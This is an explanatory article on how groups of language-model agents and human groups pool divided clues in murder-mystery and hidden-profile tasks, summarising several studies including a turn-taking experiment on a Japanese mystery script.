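# How language-model agents share clues and solve murder mysteries together

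## Murder mysteries with divided clues, and how a group can fail at them

A murder mystery game is a role-playing game in which a small group of people act as the characters in an invented crime and try to work out who committed it. Each player starts with facts that the others lack, and the group solves the crime only if players share those facts and someone reasons correctly from them. Since 2023, researchers have also had language models play these games. Each game has a known answer, so researchers can check whether a group of models combines what its members separately know.

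### The game

Before play begins, a host gives each player a character sheet or, in longer games, a whole script. It describes the character, their relationship with the victim and their movements on the day of the crime. One player, or sometimes more, also learns from it that they are the murderer. The sheet also lists private missions, which may have nothing to do with the murder. *Questioning the Unknown* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) quotes the sheet of Sylvia Costa, a head nurse in the script *Death Wears White*, who must keep her illegal organ trafficking secret.

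The order of events varies from game to game. *Deciphering Digital Detectives* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes one procedure for *jubensha*, a form of the game that became a craze in China in the late 2010s. Each player introduces their character and accounts for their time on the day of the murder, and the others may question them about it. Two rounds of open questioning follow. The players then receive cards with further clues about the victim and each other, and question one another for three more rounds before an anonymous vote. The other players, known as civilians, win if the murderer gets the most votes, and otherwise the murderer wins. Some versions also have a phase for searching the scene or talking in private.

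Under these rules, only the murderer may lie. Civilians must answer honestly and in as much detail as they can. Players may not read each other's scripts, so they learn what is in them mainly by asking questions. In a game with a single culprit, the murderer also has the advantage of knowing from the start that everyone else is innocent, while civilians don't know whether any other player is.

### Language models as players

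A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM agent is an LLM that has a role, a memory and a set of actions, and that speaks or acts turn by turn. In a murder mystery, the role comes from the character sheet, which is put in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The actions include asking a question, replying and voting.

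Running several agents in one conversation takes only a model and a controlling program. For each turn, the program picks a speaker, builds that agent's prompt from its own sheet and the others' remarks, and adds the model's reply to a transcript. Four agents may well be the same model called with four different prompts. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025), each agent sees a description of the problem, its own facts in shuffled order and the earlier messages, and has to reply in a sentence or two. At the end, every agent votes and gives a reason. Wu and colleagues add a host who asks questions from a fixed script.

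A long game can become too long to fit in the prompt, so many systems store past events and fetch some of them when needed. Nonomura and Mori (2025), in *Who speaks next?*, keep the last few turns and the agent's own recent thoughts in the prompt, and store important facts from the conversation separately. Their program turns each stored fact and the latest remark into lists of numbers, compares them, and fetches the facts closest in meaning to the remark. If the program does not fetch a clue that the agent heard twenty turns ago, the agent has to speak without it.

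### Shared clues, private clues and the hidden profile

A shared clue is a fact that every player has at the start, and a private clue is a fact that only one player has. Pooling means bringing private clues into the discussion so the whole group can use them.

In some cases the clues are scattered, and a player who has only a few of them does not know the answer. A hidden profile also misleads players, because the shared facts favour a wrong answer, while the pooled private facts reveal the right one. Social psychologists developed this design in the 1980s to study human groups. In Li and colleagues' definition, player *i* begins with *Iᵢ* = *S* ∪ *Uᵢ*, where *S* is the set of shared facts and *Uᵢ* is the set of that player's private facts. No *Iᵢ* is enough to identify the correct answer, but the union of all of them is. In their version nobody tells the agents that their facts differ,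 so an agent has no obvious reason to think that any other agent lacks a fact it has.

A group might fail because the puzzle is too hard. To test for this, researchers also run a full-information condition, in which one agent gets every fact from the start and answers alone.

### An invented case: the gardener and the nephew

Suppose the owner of a country house goes into his study at 20:45, and a maid finds his body there at 22:15. Only the gardener, the cook or the nephew could have killed him. Four detectives have divided the interviews between them and now meet to name the culprit.

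All four detectives know that the gardener quarrelled with the victim that afternoon, that his muddy boots were outside the study, and that a guest saw him near the study at 21:00. They also know that the nephew said goodbye at 20:30 and left for the last train to the city. They have no particular evidence against the cook. Each detective also has one private clue.

| Detective | Private clue | Why the gardener still looks guilty |
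|---|---|---|
| Ines | The victim was alive at 21:40 | The gardener may still have been in the house after that |
| Bruno | The gardener was in the village from 21:15 to 23:00 | He could have killed the victim soon after 21:00 and then left |
| Maud | The railway cancelled the nephew's train | Nothing places the nephew anywhere near the study |
| Tom | The cook was with guests from 21:30 until the maid found the body | This helps the cook and does nothing for the gardener |

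Each detective alone would reasonably name the gardener. Bruno's clue even makes the gardener look more suspicious, since a man who was near the study at 21:00 and in the village 15 minutes later might well have been fleeing.

When the group pools its clues, it can work out that the victim was alive at 21:40 and dead by 22:15, so the murder happened within those 35 minutes. The gardener was in the village the whole time and the cook was with guests. That leaves the nephew, whose alibi depends on a train that never ran. The quarrel, the boots and the sighting are all still true, but they have nothing to do with the murder.

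When Li and colleagues have a model write tasks like this, they ask it to confirm that each player alone would choose the wrong answer, that all the facts together leave only the right one, and that removing any single private fact makes the answer uncertain again. The gardener case passes these checks. Without Ines's clue, the murder could have happened at 21:05, so the gardener is a suspect again. Without Bruno's, the gardener and the nephew both remain suspects, and without Tom's, the cook and the nephew do. Without Maud's, all three suspects seem to have been somewhere else. A sharp detective might then doubt the train alibi, but none of the remaining clues contradicts it.

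Sharing only some of the clues can also lead the group to a new mistake. If only Ines and Bruno speak up, their clues clear the gardener. The nephew was supposedly on his way to the city, so suspicion moves to the cook.

### How the detectives can get it wrong

A group solves a mystery together in three stages. In disclosure, a player states a clue. In uptake, the other players remember it and give it proper weight. In deduction, the group draws the right conclusion. Failure at any stage can lead the group to name the same wrong suspect.

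A group can fail at disclosure through topic fixation, which means spending most of the time on one clue or question while other important clues go unmentioned. For example, the group discusses whose mud is on the boots, which flower bed it came from, and why the boots were outside the study. Ines has a note that the victim was alive at 21:40, but she never mentions it because nobody is discussing times. The other three state their clues. The group now knows that the gardener reached the village by 21:15, and concludes that he killed the victim just after 21:00 and hurried off to be seen elsewhere. That theory is sensible given what the four have said aloud.

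In an uptake failure, Ines mentions 21:40 early on, but the group still votes for the gardener. Somebody answers her with a remark about the boots, and by the time of the vote her colleagues have forgotten the clue. With LLM agents, the clue can be missing from the prompt because the program dropped the early turns, or because a summary kept the case against the gardener and left out the time. The others may also remember the clue but give it too little weight, treating it as one person's doubtful report against three facts that everybody knows.

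A group can fail at deduction even when everyone has seen and accepted all four private clues. The detectives ask whether each suspect had a chance to reach the study that evening, and find that the gardener had one at 21:00. But nobody uses 21:40 and 22:15 to work out when the murder happened, so they miss that his chance came too early and blame him again.

Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026), in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, make much the same distinctions for teams of agents that pass a short memory of their discussion to a final decision maker. Some evidence never comes up, some is mentioned but lost when the program compresses the discussion, and some reaches the decision maker, who gives it the wrong weight. This last mistake could be a failure of uptake or of deduction, and it can be hard to tell which from a real transcript.

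Failing to share a clue and ignoring one that was shared need different remedies. A rule that everyone must read out their notes would rescue the group in which Ines kept quiet, but it wouldn't help the group with the whiteboard. The full-information condition, in which a single detective has all the facts, helps narrow down the cause. If she also blames the gardener, better conversation alone is unlikely to save the group. If she names the nephew, the discussion is more likely to be at fault, though somebody still has to read the transcript to find out whether the clue the group missed was never shared or was shared and ignored.

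### What researchers measure

Culprit accuracy is the share of final votes or answers that name the true murderer. If the nephew is guilty and two of the four detectives vote for him, it is 50%. Whether the group wins depends on the voting rules. Suppose the other two votes go to the gardener and the cook. The nephew loses under the rules of Wu and colleagues because he has the most votes, but he escapes under the rules that Zhu and colleagues give their players, which require more than half the votes. Votes can also be correct by chance, since a blind guess among three suspects is right a third of the time. Culprit accuracy cannot reach 100% if the murderer has a vote and never casts it against himself. In a game of five players with one murderer, the maximum is then 80%.

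Points for revealed clues measure how much private information the detectives share. The simplest scheme would give them one point per private clue, and the whiteboard group would score four out of four despite accusing the wrong man. In Nonomura and Mori's study, experienced players awarded points of differing value when a character's own information was revealed and when the reasoning advanced, so the totals measure some deduction as well as disclosure.

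A dialogue-quality score rates the conversation itself. The rater is often an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score a conversation or an answer. Nonomura and Mori used one to grade conversations from 1 to 5 for coherence, cooperativeness and diversity (varied opinions and little repetition). Zhu and colleagues had human players rate, among other things, how well an agent portrayed its character. Wu and colleagues asked a human annotator to score naturalness, authenticity and informativeness. Informativeness is closer to a clue count than the usual rating is, because it depends on how much of the character's script an answer covers.

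A group could score well on some of these measures and still get the answer wrong. For example, four detectives who discuss the boots for an hour, politely and without contradicting themselves, could score well on coherence and cooperativeness but accuse the gardener, who is innocent.

### When withholding a clue is good play

The detectives all want the same thing, so their task is fully cooperative and nobody gains by withholding clues. Li and colleagues also use fully cooperative tasks. In one, about evacuating a village, participants earn a dollar for choosing the correct destination and another if everyone else chooses it too. With these payoffs, leaving out a decisive fact is simply a mistake.

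An ordinary murder mystery is a mixed-motive game, in which some players gain by hiding facts or lying. The gardener case becomes one if Maud plays the nephew. She knows that the train never ran because she was standing on the platform. Mentioning it could lose her the game, so she should keep it to herself and talk about the boots, which are a real clue. The player prompts in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) similarly instruct ordinary players to share clues that help the group reason, and the murderer to share real or partial clues selectively to frame others. Giving Maud points for confessing would reward bad play. When Wu and colleagues rate answers, they therefore don't mark a murderer down on informativeness for leaving out something incriminating.

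Some players have reasons both to help the group and to hide information from it. Even if Sylvia Costa has killed nobody, her mission to hide the organ trafficking conflicts with a civilian's duty to answer honestly. In *Solitary Boat Firefly*, another script that Zhu and colleagues use, Tian Chou has killed two of the four victims and must conceal both killings, but she also needs other players' clues to find out the truth about another death.

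All this makes results harder to interpret. If the civilians win, they may have reasoned well or the murderer may have lied badly, so Zhu and colleagues keep the murderer's method fixed when they compare methods for the other players. It can also be unclear why an agent avoids a question. Nonomura and Mori saw some of their agents change the subject when a question came near a secret. They thought this might be strategy, but they could not rule out that the model had lost track of the conversation.

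## Human groups solving cases with divided clues

Psychologists had been giving hidden profiles to groups of people for nearly four decades before language models began playing murder mysteries. Their experiments offer a comparison for LLM agents and several explanations of why a group misses an answer that its members could reach by combining what they know.

### The student president experiment

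*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes an experiment in which university students were asked to choose a student body president from three invented candidates. Each candidate's profile had 16 facts. Candidate A had eight positive facts, four neutral and four negative, while B and C each had four positive, eight neutral and four negative. Other students had rated the facts beforehand, so A was best only in the sense that he had more of the qualities students valued.

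In some four-person groups, everyone read all the facts. In the others, each member read all four of candidate A's negative facts but only two of his eight positive ones, and no two members had the same pair. One version made B look good to everyone, and another split the group between B and C. Together, the four members still had every fact. The researchers warned the students that the others in their group might have different information, then collected the sheets, so the students had to discuss the candidates from memory.

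When every member had read all the facts, 83% of 18 groups chose A, compared with seven of 38 groups (18%) when the facts were divided. Discussion did not correct the students' first impressions. In the version that favoured B, 61% of students preferred him before they talked and 75% afterwards. The seven groups with divided facts that chose A all happened to start with at least two members who already preferred A.

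Stasser and Titus concluded that discussion favours what everyone already knows, but their evidence was indirect. They asked students to write down what they remembered before and after the discussion. Afterwards the students recalled more of the winner's good points, which most of them had read at the start, but not significantly more of his bad points, which their colleagues could have told them. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, examined the discussions directly. Their three-person groups had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award, and spent more of their time on shared facts than on private ones.

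### Why shared facts come up more often

The explanation that Stasser and Titus gave is partly just arithmetic. Suppose that each person who holds a fact mentions it with probability *p*, whatever the others do. One holder stays silent with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* holders stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The fact therefore comes up with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of four players independently has a 30% chance of mentioning any clue they hold, a clue shared by all four comes up 76% of the time and a private clue 30% of the time. This difference arises even if the players find shared clues no more interesting than private ones.

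The gardener case needs all four private clues, and with *p* = 0.3 the chance of hearing all of them is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. For an even chance of hearing all four, each detective would have to mention their own clue with a probability of about 0.84. Adding people doesn't help, because with the same *p* a private clue still comes up only 30% of the time, while a shared clue goes from 66% in a group of three to 94% in a group of eight.

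Real groups show something similar. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier studies typically found that larger groups spent a greater proportion of their discussion on shared information. It also cites Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, which found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information.

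The formula treats each mention as independent, but in a conversation one remark prompts the next. While the detectives are discussing boots, Ines's chance of bringing up 21:40 may be close to zero. The formula also leaves out what people already believe. Stasser and Titus thought that members would mostly recall and mention facts that supported the option they already favoured, so a private clue that supports another option has a second disadvantage. Finally, the formula covers only disclosure, so a clue counts once somebody has said it, even if nobody listens.

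### Telling a group that the case has an answer

A murder mystery has an answer that can be proved, unlike the question of who would make the best student president. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), Stasser and Stewart tested whether groups would look harder for private clues if they believed the answer could be found. Students read a murder mystery and then discussed it in groups. The researchers led some groups to believe that the evidence was sufficient to identify the culprit, and others that it was not. When the critical clues were private, 67% of the groups told the evidence was sufficient named the culprit, compared with 35% of the others. The groups that expected a solution also talked more about the critical clues.

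Members solved this mystery by weighing clues that incriminated a suspect against clues that cleared one. *The Neuropeptide Oxytocin Enhances Information Sharing and Group Decision Making Quality* describes a similar murder case with three suspects and 24 clues. Each suspect has six incriminating clues. Three more clues clear B and another three clear C, which leaves A as the culprit. The shared clues point to B or C, so a group that never pools the clearing evidence accuses an innocent person.

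A third of the groups that expected a solution still failed, and stronger reasons to cooperate don't seem to prevent such failures. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes gave all members the same preferences and paid them for good choices, but most groups chose the inferior option.

### When everything has been said

*Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* (Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, 2003) reports two experiments without live group discussion. In the first, each participant received partial information about candidates for a job and then read the record of a group discussion in which every fact came out. Participants still hardly ever solved the hidden profile, even though nobody interrupted them and there was no group to agree with too early. As the title suggests, they judged new facts by whether the facts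 fitted the choice they already preferred.

Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010) roughly estimated the size of this effect by comparing individuals with real groups. They found that almost half of all groups would fail even if members exchanged everything relevant and coordinated perfectly. These are failures of uptake, which the sampling formula cannot account for.

*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* proposes another cause, which needs no social motive. Groups repeat shared arguments more often than private ones, and the paper attributes part of the failure to people not correcting for this repetition. For example, if three detectives mention the same muddy boots, the second and third mentions add no new evidence.

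### Competition inside the group

Most of these experiments assumed that members wanted to help each other. In *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, Toma and Butera (2009) varied this by instructing half of their 30 three-person groups to cooperate and half to compete. Each group investigated a road accident with four suspects, using 19 shared clues and nine critical private ones. Members knew which of their own clues were private, so they could deliberately withhold them.

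Toma and Butera steered each group member towards a different wrong suspect and gave them clues that could rule out another member's suspect. For instance, the member who suspected Mr X knew that the culprit was a man, which cleared Mrs Y, another member's suspect.

Competing members withheld more private clues than cooperating members did, but the two did not differ significantly in how many shared clues they withheld. Competing members were also less willing to give up their initial suspects, and their groups made worse decisions. Toma and Butera found that this unwillingness, rather than the amount of information shared, accounted for the worse decisions. A second experiment repeated the findings and linked the behaviour to mistrust. The explanation for the worse decisions rests on correlations between what groups did and how well they decided, so the evidence for it is weaker than the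 comparison between cooperation and competition.

### LLMs as facilitators of human groups

A facilitator helps a group run its discussion but doesn't make the decision. If groups fail because people don't speak up, a facilitator who encourages them to speak should improve their decisions. Two experiments used an LLM as the facilitator, with different results.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 281 groups of five each chose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. With one point for each good fact and one off for each bad fact, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0, but each member's own facts favoured Myloria. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message encouraging everyone to share what they knew, some had a human facilitator, and some had OpenAI's GPT-4o as a facilitator, which posted every 90 seconds. Both the human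 and AI facilitators knew nothing about the cities and were there to make sure everyone contributed and to keep track of pros and cons.

GPT-4o increased how much information groups shared, mainly by getting the least active members to take part. But neither GPT-4o nor the human facilitators significantly affected the final choice.

In the second experiment, the LLM did improve decisions. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to hire one of three professors. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Candidate A had four, and the others had three each. Each member saw four public ratings per candidate and two private ones.

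After each new message, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus. If the best option scored above 70 out of 100, GPT-5 wrote a message to the whole group or privately to one member. It had no access to the candidates' ratings, but in the group version its prompt listed which kinds of private rating each member held, which a facilitator in an ordinary meeting would rarely know.

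Without facilitation, 32.6% of groups voted unanimously for A, compared with 56.5% when an LLM facilitated, whether publicly or through private messages. Groups with a public facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 private facts about A, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups that received private messages averaged 1.9, which was not significantly higher than 1.7, even though they voted unanimously for A as often as groups with a public facilitator.

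### Did more sharing lead to better decisions?

Córdova and colleagues also worked out what each member could have known by the end of the discussion. From each member's own sheet and everything the group had mentioned, they counted the members who could see more exceptional ratings for A than for either rival. The table shows how many groups then voted unanimously for A.

| Members with grounds to choose A | No facilitation | Private messages | Messages to the group |
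|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 8 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| One | 5 of 20 | 12 of 27 | 7 of 18 |
| Two | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 |
| All three | 9 of 15 | 10 of 12 | 13 of 19 |
| All groups | 15 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 26 of 46 |

Better-informed groups made better decisions. When all three members had grounds to choose A, 70% of groups chose correctly, compared with 37% when one member or none did. Winquist and Larson found a similar pattern in their teaching award task, where decision quality depended on how much private information a group discussed, not on how much shared information it discussed.

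But extra sharing explains little of the LLM's benefit. When it sent private messages, 12 groups became fully informed, compared with 15 without facilitation, but 11 more groups chose correctly. When it messaged the whole group, 19 groups became fully informed and 26 of the 46 chose A, the correct answer. About 16 or 17 would have if they had been right as often as equally informed groups without facilitation. This estimate is rough because some of the rates come from only a handful of groups.

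Much of the remaining improvement may have come from members agreeing more often. Only a unanimous vote counted as a success, and groups with an LLM were much more likely to vote unanimously. They also sent roughly 60% more messages agreeing on a candidate. One of the three members started with information that favoured A, so a group could succeed by agreeing with that person without learning much from anyone else. In the study by Alsobay and colleagues, every member's facts favoured the same wrong city, so agreeing sooner would only have led the group to choose that city. This could explain why the two results differ, although the experiments also used different models, group sizes and payments.

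### Which explanations could apply to LLM agents

Li and colleagues compare LLM agents directly with human control groups, but even a direct comparison doesn't show why the agents fail, because people and agents could fail equally often for different reasons. In *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, Han (2026) draws on the human research without assuming that agents share human psychology.

The sampling explanation assumes the least about psychology. In one of Han's experiments, LLM workers copied logical clues into a common table, and another model used the table to pick one of 12 answers. When the table held 36% of the decisive clues on average, the final model was right 26% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 96% with 76% of the clues and 100% with all of them. The workers did not choose which clues to mention, though, so the experiment doesn't measure *p* for agents in conversation.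 Four copies of the same model also might not choose independently, since they may all find the same clue worth mentioning.

Forgetting their own clues is a less likely explanation for agents, because an agent's clue sheet usually stays in its prompt, while the students in 1985 had handed theirs in. Agents may well stick to a first choice as people do, and researchers can test this with a version of Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's design. They would give an agent its private clues, ask it to name a suspect, and then show it a discussion containing every fact. If it did worse than an agent that had all the facts from the start, the early choice would be a plausible cause. The effect of repetition is easier to test, because a researcher can change only how often the boots appear in a transcript. Competition probably needs the fewest assumptions, because an agent prompted to win as the murderer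 already has a reason to hide information.

Other explanations depend on how people feel about each other. Alsobay and colleagues mention communication apprehension (anxiety about speaking up) and social loafing (making less effort because others can do the work). In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found that groups of strangers did best on a murder mystery when everyone had the same clues, while groups containing people who knew each other did best when critical clues were private.

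When an agent is silent in a transcript, the controlling program may never have given it a turn, or the model may have treated its clue as irrelevant, even though the silence can look just like a shy person's. To attribute the silence to something like anxiety, researchers would at least need to show that the agent shares less when its prompt says that others will judge it, with the clues and the number of turns held constant. Even that would show only that the model responds to the wording of the prompt, not that it is afraid to speak.

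## The Ghost Island experiment: turn-taking and discussions stuck on one clue

An agent that never gets a turn cannot share its clue, so the way a program picks the next speaker may affect how much the group learns. In *Who speaks next?*, Nonomura and Mori compared three ways of picking the speaker, using a four-player murder mystery and a system they call Murder Mystery Agents. Conversations ran most smoothly when a player who was asked a question had to answer it in the next turn. Even then, players in some conversations spent most of their turns on a single clue.

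### The case on Ghost Island

The agents play *The Ghost Island Murder Case*, a script sold in Japan. Former members of a college tennis team reunite on an isolated island after three years, and somebody kills a woman called Erika. The death of their friend Akira three years earlier is a second mystery.

Kozue Taniguchi is straightforward and murdered Erika. Takeshi Kanemoto looks flashy but is sincere. He killed Akira and argued with Erika on the night she died. Yukiko Shiraishi looks after the others and tends to overthink. She wrote something with a red lipstick and must keep the lipstick secret. Masato Nishino is energetic and sometimes fails to read the room. He blames himself for Akira's death, and his missions are to find Erika's killer and to return a ring that Akira had meant to give to his partner.

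Each agent started with its own character sheet and only superficial facts about the others. Masato's sheet, for example, puts him in the lounge from 20:45 to 22:00, looking for the ring with the manager, Ms Iori. Nonomura and Mori ran only the discussion phase of the game, so the agents did not search the island, talk in private or vote.

### How an agent gets to speak

At the start of every turn, all four agents go through a think step. A model reads each agent's prompt and returns a short plan, a choice between "speak" and "listen", and a whole number from 0 to 9 rating the plan's importance. In one example, Kozue plans to question the others and Yukiko is worried about the missing ring. Both choose to speak, and Kozue gets the turn because her score is 9 and Yukiko's is 7. If two scores are equal, the program picks at random. If everyone chose to listen, the previous speaker would carry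 on, but this never happened in the 500 think steps that Nonomura and Mori analysed. They attribute this to the missions, which players can complete only by talking.

The agents hardly used the scale. The scores in that analysis were all 7, 8 or 9, so ties must have been common.

| Player | What the player has to hide | Scores of 7 | Scores of 8 | Scores of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozue | She murdered Erika | 2% | 48% | 50% |
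| Takeshi | He killed Akira | 6% | 53% | 41% |
| Yukiko | The lipstick | 8% | 69% | 23% |
| Masato | Little that bears on the case | 16% | 73% | 12% |

Nonomura and Mori suggest that Kozue and Takeshi scored highest because they had the most serious secrets and wanted to steer the conversation away from them. If so, giving the turn to the character with the highest score tends to let the murderer lead the discussion in a murder mystery.

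Once the program has picked a speaker, another model call writes the remark. The prompt for this call includes the character sheet, a shared transcript of the last five turns, the agent's own last five thoughts and five notes from its store of facts, which a model writes from earlier remarks. The program picks the notes *k* whose vectors (lists of numbers) *E*(*k*) have the highest cosine similarity to the vector *E*(*u*) of the latest remark *u*:

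cos(*E*(*u*), *E*(*k*)) = *E*(*u*) · *E*(*k*) / (|*E*(*u*)| |*E*(*k*)|)

The result is highest when the vectors point in the same direction, but it does not measure whether a note matters to the case.

After each remark, the program can also check whether somebody is obliged to reply. This idea comes from conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that studies how people organise talk. In the 1970s, Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson described how speakers take turns. Many remarks come in adjacency pairs, such as a question and its answer, or an invitation and its acceptance or refusal. The first half of a pair obliges someone to supply the second, and if the speaker addresses it to one person, that person should speak next.

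Murder Mystery Agents uses a model to detect such first halves. When Kozue asks, "Masato, where were you around that time?", the model labels this as a question for Masato. He gets the next turn, and his prompt marks that turn as a response. He is required to reply, but his reply can still be incomplete or false.

GPT-4o wrote the remarks and detected the questions. To save money, Nonomura and Mori used the weaker and already dated GPT-3.5-turbo for the notes and for the think step, which decided when each agent should speak. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-3.5-turbo in 2023, so the results describe agents of that period.

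### Three ways to choose the speaker

Nonomura and Mori generated 50 conversations of ten turns under each of three turn-taking rules. With random order, the program shuffles the players every round, so each speaks two or three times in ten turns. With self-selection, the importance scores determine who speaks next. Under the third rule, the player addressed in the last remark speaks next, or self-selection applies if the remark addressed nobody in particular.

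In the example of random turn order, Masato says he saw Takeshi running from the beach at 22:05 and asks whether something happened. Kozue and Yukiko then ask Takeshi other questions before he gets a turn. When he does, he talks about going back to his cottage and leaves out the beach. Masato asks again in turn 7, and Takeshi explains in turn 9 that he felt someone approaching from the direction of the cliff.

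Self-selection had a different problem. In the example, Kozue takes seven of the ten turns, including five in a row, and nobody can answer her until she stops. She ends by asking "Takeshi, what were you talking about with Erika?" twice in a row. Yukiko never speaks, although Kozue asks her several questions.

When the addressed player has to answer first, the conversation sounds much more like an interview. Kozue asks whether anyone saw anything in the lounge, and Masato says he was there looking for a ring but noticed nothing else. "I see, thank you," she replies, and moves on to Yukiko, who also answers. Later Kozue says she saw Erika arguing with someone and asks Takeshi who it was. "Ah, that was me," he admits. But Kozue, who is the murderer, still speaks in half the turns, and in one of them she suggests that "someone" might have approached Erika after Takeshi left.

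### Fewer breakdowns and higher ratings

To measure how smoothly the conversations ran, Nonomura and Mori counted dialogue breakdowns, meaning remarks that disrupt a conversation. They gave GPT-4 a list of 11 kinds of breakdown, adapted from earlier research on chat systems. The list includes ignoring a question, repeating something, contradicting oneself and changing the topic without explanation. GPT-4 also judged coherence, cooperativeness and diversity. Three people who had played murder mysteries for years awarded points for clues and reasoning.

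| Rule | Breakdowns in ten turns | Usual LLM-judge scores (out of 5) | Experts' mean points (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 to 8 | 4 | 5.89 (3.07) |
| Self-selection | 1 to 8 | 2 to 4 | 4.61 (2.08) |
| Addressed player first | Usually about 1 | 4 or 5 | 7.45 (4.13) |

Making the addressed player answer first significantly reduced breakdowns compared with either of the other rules (*p* < 0.001 for both). Agents ignored fewer questions, repeated themselves less, and made fewer abrupt changes of topic.

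The LLM judge also rated these conversations significantly higher than the self-selected ones on all three measures, and higher than the random-order ones on cooperativeness and diversity. The difference in coherence from random order was not significant (*p* = 0.084). Nonomura and Mori think this is because random order guarantees everyone another turn, so players can still answer a question, even if late.

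Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave broadly the same results when Nonomura and Mori used them in place of GPT-4. The ratings depended more on how much of a conversation the judge saw. When it graded each turn separately, coherence scores were abnormally high under every rule, because a single remark offers few chances for contradiction.

The breakdown count is an imperfect guide to how well a group is solving a mystery, because a useful remark can count as a breakdown. Suppose the detectives in the gardener case are discussing the boots and Ines suddenly says that the victim was alive at 21:40. GPT-4 could mark her remark as an unexplained change of topic, although the group cannot solve the case without it.

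*When2Speak* (2026), which presents a dataset for teaching models when to join a group conversation, also points out that an agent with a useful answer may still need to stay silent to avoid interrupting the conversation. That advice may suit an assistant in a group chat, but it doesn't suit Ines.

### The experts' points

The experts' scoring is closer to what the players need to do. Their guide gives 1 point for mentioning an ordinary fact from a character's prompt and 3 points for a fact central to the case or one that a character wants to hide, such as Takeshi's argument with Erika. Completing a mission unrelated to the murder earns 5 points. Revealing Erika's killer and revealing Akira's killer earn 10 points each.

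Two of the three experts had also hosted games. They scored all 150 conversations in random order and largely agreed about which items deserved points, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.77 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement).

Only one difference between the rules was significant. The experts gave an average of 7.45 points to conversations in which the addressed player answered first, and 4.61 to those with self-selection (*p* < 0.001). Conversations in which the addressed player answered first also averaged 1.56 points more than those in random order, but chance could explain that difference.

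Fifty conversations per rule may have been too few to detect the gap of 1.56 points, which is about half the standard deviation of the random-order scores. By a rough calculation, researchers would need more than 100 conversations per rule for a good chance of detecting a true gap of that size after correcting for three comparisons.

In an earlier version of *Who speaks next?*, Nonomura and Mori scored the conversations themselves and found significant differences between all three rules. Scores centred on about 8 points when the addressed player answered first and on about 4 under the other two rules. Nonomura and Mori warned that their own subjectivity might have influenced the results. The breakdown statistics are identical in both versions, so the outside experts were probably scoring the same conversations, but they rated random order more favourably than Nonomura and Mori had.

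Random order helps disclosure in one way, by letting quiet players speak. Masato rarely rates his own plans a 9, so under self-selection he may wait a long time for a turn, regardless of what he knows. The experts gave some random-order conversations more than 10 points.

### Six turns on a lipstick

Even when the addressed player had to answer first, some conversations scored only 4 to 6 points. Nonomura and Mori found that low-scoring conversations could stay on one topic too long. They print one example and don't count how many others had the same problem.

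The discussion begins well. Kozue says she saw Erika arguing with someone near the observation deck at about 21:45, and asks if anyone knows about it. Takeshi says he was there too, but sensed someone nearby and ran away. Yukiko asks if he saw anyone, and he says it was too dark.

Takeshi then takes a second turn in a row and asks Yukiko about the bright red lipstick in her bag. She says she doesn't remember it and wonders if it is a prank. Takeshi thinks it may have been Erika's and asks if anyone saw her wearing it. Kozue says she did and adds, "I wonder why that lipstick was in Yukiko's bag." Masato repeats her words exactly and suggests a connection with the argument. In the tenth and last turn, he speculates that someone planted the lipstick, or that Erika was trying to tell them something.

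The group spent six of its ten turns on the lipstick without learning that Yukiko had written with it, a fact worth 3 points. Under this speaking rule, six turns earn about 4.5 points on average (7.45 × 6/10). A confession from Yukiko would therefore have earned less than the average for six turns, although players can also pick up single points for ordinary facts along the way.

The change of topic also meant that the group missed a clue it had nearly reached. Kozue had opened by asking about the argument, and Takeshi was the person arguing. Naming him was worth 3 points, as much as the truth about the lipstick. Takeshi had a good reason to talk about Yukiko's bag instead, and nobody went back to ask him who had been arguing. The transcript doesn't show whether the model brought up the lipstick to protect him.

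The lipstick was also a bad topic to get stuck on, because Yukiko, who knew the truth, had been told to hide it. Her denial gave the others no useful information, so they guessed. More turns on the same question would probably have produced more guesses, unless one of the others had evidence to contradict her.

### Why the discussion stayed there

Nonomura and Mori give two explanations. One is that their system chooses who speaks but doesn't control the topic. It doesn't track how long the group has spent on a clue or what else is left to discuss. They suggest adding a mechanism that would adjust the time spent on each topic according to how important its information is.

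Their other explanation is that ten turns may be too few. Human games are much longer. Yamamoto, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *JMDC-MM*, recorded eight murder mystery games, each played by four students for about 90 minutes. The games contained 2,484 utterances, or about 310 each, so ten turns would cover about 3% of a game.

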